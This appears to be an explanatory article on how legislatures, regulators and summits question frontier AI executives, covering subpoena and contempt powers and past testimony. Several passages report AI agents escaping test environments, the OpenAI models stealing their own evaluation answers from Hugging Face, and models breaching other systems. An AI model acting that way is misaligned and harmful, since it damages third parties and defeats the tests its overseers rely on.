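# AI company leaders before government inquiries and at international AI summits

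## What are AI inquiries and summits, and who speaks for the companies at them?

Since 2023, legislatures, governments and international bodies have questioned the leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of the proceedings involve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) appear less often. Nvidia supplies the chips on which most advanced AI runs, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some of the longest testimony of 2026.

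The setting affects how far readers can rely on what an executive says. Executives who answer a committee under oath face follow-up questions and possible prosecution for deliberate lies, but they can make a promise at a summit without being cross-examined and break it without legal penalty.

### The kinds of forum

A public hearing is a session in which a legislative committee questions witnesses in the open. The committee's chair calls it, so in the US Congress the majority party controls the calendar. US committees can choose whether to swear in their witnesses, and many do. A hearing produces a transcript and usually a video, but on its own it doesn't produce a finding. It also gives legislators a platform. Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 to explain how Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China. The chair, Tim Scott, told him at the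 outset that he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Cities hold hearings too. The New York City Council heard staff of four AI companies under oath on 5 October 2026.

A parliamentary inquiry takes longer, and hearings are one stage of it. A house of parliament refers a subject to a committee, with terms of reference that set the scope. The committee invites written submissions, questions witnesses (mostly in public) and writes a report with recommendations, and the government then replies. The Australian Senate made such a reference on 13 May 2026, with terms that cover existing and future deals between the government and global AI companies, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres*. Australian committees may put witnesses on oath but often don't,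 and false evidence can be a contempt of parliament either way.

Inquiries can be slow. The Australian Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI in March 2024, the committee published its final report that November, and the government tabled its response some sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). A newer body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. According to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, this committee has a broad mandate, from national security to living standards, and must report to Parliament with findings and recommendations.

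Any legislator can send a company written questions and publish the letter, without going through a committee. The company does not answer under oath, and it can decline to answer unless a committee backs the request with a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. On 10 August 2026, 29 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, and 22 members signed a similar letter to Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026), they used letters because members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness.

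In a closed briefing, executives meet legislators or officials out of public view. A single legislator can arrange one, and it usually leaves no public record. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, invited Altman and Huang to his office in late July 2026, and his spokesperson would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, 2026). Closed sessions can also be formal. Two days before his Senate hearing, Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours from leaders of two House committees, who planned to release a transcript (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). The House also holds less formal roundtables. At one in April 2026, members of an Oversight subcommittee met with AI executives, academics and business users,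 and mostly aired their worries, judging by WTOP News' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

The government that hosts an international summit chooses the guests. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva to follow in 2027. Some sessions are public and others closed, and no one speaks under oath. Governments may sign a summit declaration, and companies may make voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government. Neither is legally binding. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to publish safety frameworks. These are policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

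At a UN meeting, a body of member states issues the invitation. The Security Council may invite outsiders to brief it, normally in an open session with a published record. They speak as guests, not under oath, and cannot vote on the Council's decisions. Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, Altman in person and Amodei by remote link. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) also listed Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as speakers.

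Regulators also question executives, under different rules. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought testimony from Anthropic executives in October 2026, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*, which relayed a report in The Hill. An FTC investigation is largely private and can lead to a case against the company.

### What each side wants

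The August letter to OpenAI is a good guide to what legislators want because it puts their demands in writing. They asked for facts that only the company holds, such as how many times in the past year a model in internal use had taken unauthorised action outside its boundaries. They also asked about one incident: when the testing began, whether anyone had warned that it could go wrong, and at what point OpenAI could have halted it. They wanted OpenAI to commit to guardrails before it pursued AI that improves itself. Finally, they asked what OpenAI still did not know.

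Legislators also want views on rules they are drafting. The New York council asked the companies about its own proposed legislation, and its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that none of the four witnesses could give a figure and that Menin called their answers "troubling at best". A committee still learns something when a company admits that it has no estimate.

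Companies also bring their own requests. In June 2026, Altman went to Washington to urge lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject a system of government approvals before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Google's witness in New York argued for a "comprehensive" federal framework. Amodei has asked for more legal requirements than either. His essay of 30 November, summarised in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent auditors with employee-like access, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer may use its newest model to train the next. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, among others.

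Some of the requests have little to do with safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence in Sydney in October 2026, developers were awaiting Australian clearance for large data centres in which the two companies had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. AI companies also want Australia to relax its copyright law so they can train models on books and music, though Anthropic's envoy told the committee his company had "never tried to dictate" on the subject, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported. A company may also want a rule so that it doesn't have to set the standard itself, which OpenAI's witness said would be one effect of a legal duty to disclose incidents.

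### Who speaks for the company

Legislators usually ask for the chief executive, who can commit the company on the spot and cannot refer the question to a superior, but they do not always get one. In September 2026 an Australian Senate inquiry called Altman and Amodei (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). A day later, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that neither company would attend the hearing on 1 October.

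A chief executive may also know less than the committee hopes. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he heard most from Huang were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian joint committee that Altman did not know about an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health portal when he met the deputy prime minister in early September, although others at the company did. An outsider can hardly tell whether an executive does not know something or would rather not say, so it helps to question a second witness from the same company. The House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the day after Huang, and members said afterwards that he had contradicted his chief executive.

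A senior executive with operational knowledge can describe what the company did and when. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which probes its models for dangerous capabilities, to New York. It sent its head of safeguards, David Orr, to the Sydney hearing, where he told the committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government systems. Orr knew about the search, but the committee could not repeat it. Kwon, OpenAI's witness at the same hearing, holds a more general post and had the rank to apologise on the company's behalf and announce changes in how it notifies victims.

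A regional policy head knows the local bills and the company's position on them. David Masters, who leads Anthropic's policy work for Australia and New Zealand, told the committee that the company was open to a law on disclosing breaches. Such a witness has usually had no part in building or testing the models, so questions about an incident tend to go unanswered or be passed to a colleague. In New York, three of the four companies sent policy staff, which may explain some of Menin's frustration at the lack of direct replies. It does not explain all of it, because a policy director could have prepared for her question about who is legally liable when a model causes death or serious financial harm.

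### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, his first appearance before Congress |
| 13 September 2023 | Senators hear Altman, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and others in a closed forum |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
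| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman testifies to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit; Altman and Amodei attend |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 10 August 2026 | House Democrats send written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 September 2026 | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council |
| 29 September 2026 | Six technology chief executives meet President Trump at the White House and sign a voluntary accord |
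| 5 October 2026 | Four companies testify to the New York City Council; SpaceXAI stays away |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence to the Australian joint committee |
| 1 and 3 December 2026 | Huang answers House members in private, then senators in public |

### Why demand for testimony rose in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models were running as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and took the answers to their own evaluation from a database there. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on 16 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under test had reached the open internet. One model published software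 that ended up on 15 real systems, and another compromised a company's application. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had breached another company, and Google later reported incidents too. The Next Web, which described the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, observed that no regulator had caught any of them. Irregular, a security firm that all three companies had used for testing, told Reuters that the Anthropic and Meta incidents came from a misconfigured environment and were not escapes. Legislators had no logs with which to check that, and the August letters opened with this complaint. In September the Senate began investigating OpenAI, which International Business Times covered in *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

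That same month Amodei and Altman both called for slower development of AI, while their companies kept advancing their own systems, ABC News noted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He later told the New York council that he thought loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, was more likely than not. After these warnings, the obvious questions for legislators to ask the chief executives were what they had seen that made them want to slow down and why they did not simply do so. Washington was in no hurry to act on the calls, according to the headline of ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The White House accord of 29 September relied largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on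 preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Six days later, Menin opened her hearing by saying that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason". On 30 November Amodei and Altman renewed their calls, and Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which he described as "very substantial" in so close a race, The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported.

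## Can a legislature make an AI executive appear?

The US Congress can force a chief executive who lives in California to testify if the majority party in the chamber wants it to. The British and Australian parliaments have much the same legal powers, but they cannot enforce them against someone who stays in the United States. Committees in all three legislatures start with an invitation, which most witnesses accept. The legal powers serve mainly as a threat, which is often enough. *The power to compel the attendance of witnesses* (2023), a paper on committees of the New South Wales parliament, notes that the prospect of a summons often persuades reluctant witnesses and that committees there have issued very few summonses since 2000.

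### The US Congress

A committee chair usually starts by writing to the executive to propose a date. If the executive refuses or stalls, the committee can issue a subpoena. Some committees let the chair sign it alone, and others require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member.

The chairs of three House committees threatened Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 11 November 2026, with a subpoena, but he appeared without one. They had written to him on 4 November to request a closed briefing, and one of them, John Moolenaar, said all three would use their subpoena power if he did not come, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers negotiating for Jensen Huang to appear before Congress*. A second letter proposed an interview on 1 December and told him to confirm by 8 p.m. on 13 November "or a subpoena will be issued", as IANS's *US* (2026) reported. Huang came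 on 1 December, and the chairmen published the transcript three days later, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) announced. They could still have subpoenaed him after he resigned, because Congress can subpoena private citizens as well as serving executives.

Anyone who receives a valid subpoena is legally required to comply unless they have a privilege or other legal justification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enforcing Compliance with Congressional Subpoenas* quotes a warning from Congress's research service that without enforcement, a subpoena would become "a formalized request".

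The Congressional Research Service sets out three ways to enforce a congressional subpoena. The best known is criminal contempt, in which the committee recommends a citation, the full chamber votes on it, and the presiding officer certifies the case to the US attorney in Washington, who can put it before a grand jury. Conviction carries between one and twelve months in jail, plus a fine. But the US attorney works for the executive branch and may decline to prosecute. The chamber can also bring a civil case asking a federal judge to order the witness to comply, and a witness who defies the order is in contempt of court. Finally, under "inherent contempt", the chamber can have its own officers arrest the witness and hold them until they comply. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2019) called this power "long-dormant", and neither chamber has used it since the 1930s.

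Prosecutions are rare but do happen. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House committee. Congress has also acted against company heads. In 2016 the Senate sued Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, and a judge ordered him to hand over documents. In September 2024 the Senate voted to hold Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in criminal contempt for ignoring a subpoena to testify, the first time it had held anyone in criminal contempt since 1971.

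In July 2023, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, nearly faced a contempt vote in a dispute over documents. The House Judiciary Committee's *Resolution Recommending That the House of Representatives Find Mark Zuckerberg in Contempt* (2023) was ready, and Republicans said he had "willfully refused" to comply with their subpoena (Amiri, 2023, *House Republicans want to hold Mark Zuckerberg in contempt*). The chair, Jim Jordan, postponed the vote after Meta handed over more material.

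House committees generally hold hearings and issue subpoenas only if the majority wants them to, so House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath in August 2026 had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explained. House rules do let a committee's minority call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing that the chair has already arranged, but the minority cannot compel them to appear. A few majority members can also vote with the minority for a subpoena that their chair opposes.

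Elections can therefore change an executive's legal position even when the law stays the same. The Business Times described "sweeping Democratic victories" in the November 2026 midterms, and Republicans control Congress only until January. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has promised public hearings on Nvidia, whereas his Republican predecessor questioned Huang in private, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*. An executive who could safely ignore a Democrat's request in August may receive a subpoena from the same legislator in the new year.

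A federal agency with subpoena powers does not need the majority's permission to use them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The companies must give those documents to the agency, and Congress would have to request them separately.

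### The House of Commons

In the Commons, select committees do most of this work, each following one government department or subject. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, explains that the House has delegated to them its power to "send for persons, papers and records". Committees seldom start by using this power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), for example, announced invitations rather than summonses to a session on 13 October.

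If someone in the UK declines an invitation, the committee can order them to attend. If they ignore the order, the committee cannot punish them and has to report the matter to the House. The House can issue its own order and refer the case to its Committee of Privileges. That committee advises on whether the person has committed a contempt and what the penalty should be, and the House then votes.

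Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, went through each of these steps. In 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee invited and then ordered him to give evidence on fake news, but he did not appear. On 7 June the House told him to promise, by 6 p.m. on 11 June, that he would appear by 20 June. He ignored that too, according to the Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019). The Committee of Privileges found him in contempt but would not recommend prison, because the House had earlier decided to use its penal powers "as sparingly as possible", The Herald reported. The House admonished him by passing a motion of formal disapproval. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

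Two former staff of the *News of the World* newspaper received the same penalty in 2016 for misleading an earlier culture committee. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone for contempt in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it could do either today.

Members of Parliament know that their power to summon witnesses is weak. One member of the Committee of Privileges wrote in PoliticsHome's *It is time to give select committees more teeth* that people in the committee corridors had whispered for years "that our powers had no teeth". Wired-Gov reported that in 2021 the committee published a draft bill that would have made ignoring a summons a crime, with the courts deciding on a fine or imprisonment. The committee recommended legislation again in June 2022, and the government responded that October, according to the publication list in the committee's *Select Committees and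 Contempts*. The law had not been passed when the inquiry closed in May 2024.

### The Australian Parliament

Australian Senate committees follow a similar procedure, backed by a modern statute. The Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees*, a guide last updated in July 2023, says that committees normally invite witnesses and issue a summons only after "a deliberate decision that the circumstances warrant" one. The committee's secretary signs the summons. If the witness refuses, the committee reports the refusal to the Senate, which can send the case to its privileges committee. The full Senate can also bypass the committee and order a named witness to appear. *Chapter 30*, the Senate's commentary on its rules, describes this as "relatively common".

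Party control matters less in Australia than in Washington, because the governing party rarely has a Senate majority and smaller parties chair some of the inquiries. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reported that an inquiry chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens invited Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in September 2026, while a second committee, led by the governing Labor party, had not.

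The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 lets either house punish contempt with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. As of July 2023, the Senate had never imposed either penalty. Its guide says it prefers "an educative and preventative approach", and it has accepted apologies and remedial action. The House of Representatives has jailed people for contempt once, in 1955, when it sent a newspaper owner and a journalist to prison for three months.

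### What happens at the border: Facebook and the Commons in 2018

A legislature cannot enforce these powers outside its territory. An officer of the House of Commons has no authority in California, and American courts do not jail people for ignoring a foreign parliament. Even delivering a summons can be difficult. New South Wales law requires someone to hand it to the witness in person, and OLoan (2023) thought the 1901 statute behind it very unlikely to apply to anyone outside the state. The state parliament has the constitutional power to legislate beyond its borders, but that act does not explicitly do so. A clearer statute might settle the legal question, but there would still be no one in California to enforce the summons.

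The Commons culture committee, chaired by Damian Collins, ran into this limit in 2018 when it tried to question Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica. Newspapers had revealed that March that the political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg sent his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, according to Silicon UK. On 1 May the committee wrote again, asking Zuckerberg himself to appear on 24 May. It would issue a formal summons if he declined, according to DW's *UK Parliament threatens Zuckerberg with summons* (2018). In a statement published by the Columbia Journalism Review, Collins conceded that Zuckerberg, an American living in California, did not normally come under Parliament's jurisdiction, but said that he would "the next time he enters the country". Collins had seen reports that Zuckerberg would visit the European Parliament that month.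 Zuckerberg went to Brussels but did not appear before the committee.

The committee then formed an "International Grand Committee" of 24 legislators from nine countries, who together represented 447 million people, and held a seven-hour session in November. By then Zuckerberg had refused three times, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019). Facebook sent Richard Allan, a policy executive. The extra legislators brought publicity, but they had no more legal power over Zuckerberg than the British members did.

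Ted Kramer, on the other hand, was in London on business in November 2018. He had founded Six4Three, a small American app developer that was suing Facebook in California, and he had access to internal Facebook documents from 2012 to 2014 that the Californian court had sealed. The committee ordered him to hand them over. Two days later, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's special report *Mr Kramer's failure to comply with the Committee's Order* (2018) recorded that he had not done so. The serjeant at arms, who enforces the House's orders, reportedly went to Kramer's hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline. Kramer gave in rather than risk a finding of contempt.

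The committee published 250 pages on 5 December, and Zuckerberg, who had declined its questions for more than a year, replied on his Facebook page within four hours. He wrote that the emails were only part of the company's discussions. Facebook also complained that someone had "selectively leaked" the Six4Three documents to tell one side of the story, CNN (2019) reported. The complaint was reasonable, since the papers came from an opponent in a lawsuit and the committee chose which pages to print. Still, they contained things that a well-prepared witness would probably not have volunteered. In one email from January 2013, Zuckerberg answered "Yup, go for it" when a colleague proposed cutting off Vine, a competing video app, from Facebook's data on users' friends.

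So the summons worked, but against a man the committee had no quarrel with, who had to choose between obeying a British committee and obeying an American court. Zuckerberg could avoid the same treatment by staying out of Britain. According to Nieman Lab's *It’s time for a “radical shift in the balance of power* (2019), the committee's final report said that Zuckerberg had "shown contempt" and that Facebook had deliberately sent executives who could not answer its questions. That was the committee's opinion, and the House never found him in legal contempt.

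### What a witness risks, and what protects them

In the United States, a witness who lies under oath commits perjury. Lying without an oath can also be a crime, because a separate federal law on false statements covers unsworn answers to a congressional investigation. Both offences carry up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew a statement was false and that it mattered to the inquiry, so a wrong forecast about AI is not a crime. "I do not recall" is hard to prosecute because the government would have to prove that the witness did remember.

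The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution lets a witness refuse to answer a question if the truth might help to convict them. A company cannot claim this right, and an executive cannot normally use it to withhold the company's records. Congress can override the right by obtaining a court order that grants the witness immunity. Prosecutors then may not use the testimony against the witness, except in a case about false testimony. Without such an order, prosecutors and private litigants can quote what an executive tells a committee, so a company already facing lawsuits over its products has a good reason to let lawyers draft the answers.

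The balance is nearly the opposite in Britain and Australia, where witnesses have a weaker right to stay silent but much stronger protection for what they say. An Australian witness may object that an answer would be self-incriminating, and the committee must consider the objection but may still insist on an answer. The courts cannot use the evidence against the witness, though Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Criminal Offence of Contempt of an Australian Senate Inquiry* notes an exception for cases about perjury or contempt. This protection comes from parliamentary privilege, which gives witnesses the same immunity as senators. It does not cover an executive who repeats the same claim to reporters outside the hearing.

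Australian witnesses also have a right to reasonable notice and may ask to bring a lawyer. They can ask to be heard in private, which could help an executive who has to describe a security weakness, but the committee or the Senate can still publish the evidence later.

A Commons witness has a similar privilege, dating from the Bill of Rights of 1689, and has no right to refuse a question because the answer might be incriminating. Commons committees can administer an oath but rarely do. Someone who misleads a committee when not under oath risks being found in contempt, with the same modest consequences that Cummings faced.

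### One executive, three refusals

Suppose the head of a frontier AI company, an American who lives in San Francisco, refuses invitations from a US Senate committee, a Commons select committee and an Australian Senate committee.

The US committee can issue a subpoena within days if its chair has the necessary support, and can have someone deliver it to the executive's home or office. If the executive still doesn't appear, the committee can ask the full Senate to refer the case for prosecution or to seek a federal court order. Either could take months. During that time, the executive's lawyers would negotiate over the date, the subjects and whether a private interview would be enough, and the most likely outcome is a deal on such terms. If the chair wants to avoid a fight, the committee won't issue a subpoena, and its minority members can do little more than write letters.

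The Commons committee can repeat the invitation, offer a video link or accept a deputy. If the company has an office in London, the committee can order managers who work there to attend and to bring papers. It can also resolve to summon the chief executive on their next visit, as Collins threatened to do. Once the executive arrives in the UK, an official can deliver the order, and refusing it could lead to a finding of contempt. Judging by the Cummings case, the executive would then receive an admonishment and could leave the country.

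The Australian committee has the same options with the company's local staff. If the chief executive came to Sydney, the committee could serve a summons there, and an executive who refused to appear could be jailed or fined under existing law. The Senate has never imposed such a penalty, and the maximum fine is trivial for a company of this size. The government has more bargaining power than the committee because AI companies want it to relax copyright law.

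## What have AI executives told the US Congress?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each told a Senate subcommittee that powerful AI models should have to pass safety tests before release. In 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a different Senate committee that making companies wait for government approval would be disastrous. Congress passed no general law on the safety of advanced models after the testimony in either year. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of both parties asked how it had happened. Altman spoke with members privately, a written reply left many of their questions unanswered, and an outside evaluator spoke about the risks at a hearing.

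### Altman asks for a licence, May 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The hearing opened with a recording that sounded like Blumenthal. It began, "Too often we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal then explained that software had imitated his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who has long criticised the AI industry.

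Senators asked about elections, jobs, copyright and what a law should contain. Altman told them that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed licensing and testing requirements that would apply before a model's release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He described his proposals most fully when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any project above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. The agency would enforce safety standards, and independent experts would audit companies against them. One dangerous capability he suggested testing for was a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet. Three years later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while trying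 to get the answers to a test.

Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), asked for a little less, suggesting "licensing or registration" for models above a threshold. Under registration, a company tells the government what it is building but does not have to wait for permission, as it would under licensing. Most of the press coverage concerned licensing, as did most of the later argument about whether Altman had changed his mind.

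Altman said oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, in testimony reported by GeekWire (2023). When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the line should be, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure but a test of capabilities would be better. He said a model that could help design new biological agents, for example, would need a licence.

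The agency could be American or global, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Several senators liked the idea of a federal agency, including Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Montgomery did not support the idea, and IBM wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit. Blumenthal worried that an agency without enough money and scientists would be no match for the companies it regulated.

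Marcus may have made the most useful intervention of the day, because without it the committee would probably have moved on from Altman's first answer. Blumenthal had asked Altman about his gravest fears and suggested he might mean the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told them what was. When they pressed him, Altman said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world.

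Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Public information suggests he kept to that. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

His licensing proposal came closest to becoming policy that September, when Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not pass such a law. In October 2023 President Biden adopted part of the idea in an executive order. It required companies that trained models above a set amount of computing power to report their safety tests to the government, but they did not need permission to release the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year Blumenthal and Hawley introduced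 a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before deploying them. It has not become law.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons, July 2023

Dario Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, together with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He spent less time than Altman on who should regulate AI and more on the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months to find out whether its models could do this. Some of the necessary steps depend on knowledge that is hard to find online or in textbooks. AI systems could already fill in a few of those steps, though unreliably, and he expected that they might be able to fill in all of them within two or three years.

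Amodei recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to stored models, so that adversaries could not obtain any of it. He also recommended that new models be required to pass safety tests before release, some run by outside experts and national security officials. Finally, he said the government should pay for research into testing, because nobody yet had a reliable way to discover everything a model could do before the public used it.

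The last of these points is a weakness in Amodei's own proposal as well as in Altman's. Requiring a model to pass a test protects people only if the test can find the danger. An agency with poor tests might approve a harmful model and give the public false confidence in it. Amodei therefore thought Congress should fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards. He was open to either a new or an existing agency enforcing the rules.

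He got part of what he asked for, but it is voluntary. In November 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It tests models that companies choose to share and cannot stop a release.

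His forecast held up fairly well. In May 2025, less than two years after the hearing, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. The company called the safeguards a precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model could give such help. Anthropic made this judgement itself, about a product it was selling, and the senators who had heard the forecast had no independent way to check it.

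### The closed forums of autumn 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings would be too slow and too shallow for AI. He, another Democrat and two Republicans organised nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. More than 60 senators attended the 13 September forum. Its guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and the heads of Google and Microsoft, as well as union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. The public and press could not watch, nobody took an oath, and senators could not question the guests as they would at a hearing.

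Public accounts of that session come mainly from people who talked to reporters as they left. Schumer said he had asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI and that everyone had raised a hand. This showed only limited agreement, because guests who wanted a licensing agency and guests who wanted research subsidies could both have raised a hand. The guests disagreed sharply on other matters. According to press accounts, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that his organisation had got Meta's openly available model to explain how to make a biological weapon, and Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such information online. At a hearing, senators could have asked both men for evidence in public.

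Hawley did not attend and called the event a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to billionaires lobbying senators in private without having to take questions. Schumer argued that people speak more frankly without cameras, and he brought in critics who rarely get to argue with a chief executive face to face. His office also published written statements from participants, so the forums left more of a record than most closed meetings.

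The four organisers published their conclusions in May 2024, recommending at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI and leaving most of the safety rules to Senate committees. More than two years later, the Associated Press reported that Congress "has done little to follow up" (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, ABC News, 2026).

### Altman asks for a light touch, May 2025

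By the time Altman next testified, on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Altman appeared with Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator, chief executive of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. The senators were mainly interested in how to stay ahead of China, how to build data centres and power plants faster, and how government might hinder those efforts.

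Cruz presented the choice as one between American freedom and European-style prior approval. Altman agreed that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for the country's lead. He asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch", and said it was hard to see how a company could comply with 50 different sets of state rules. He told the committee that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far.

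Cruz then backed a provision in that summer's budget bill to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress had still enacted neither the strict federal system nor the light one that Altman had requested.

### How OpenAI's position on licensing moved

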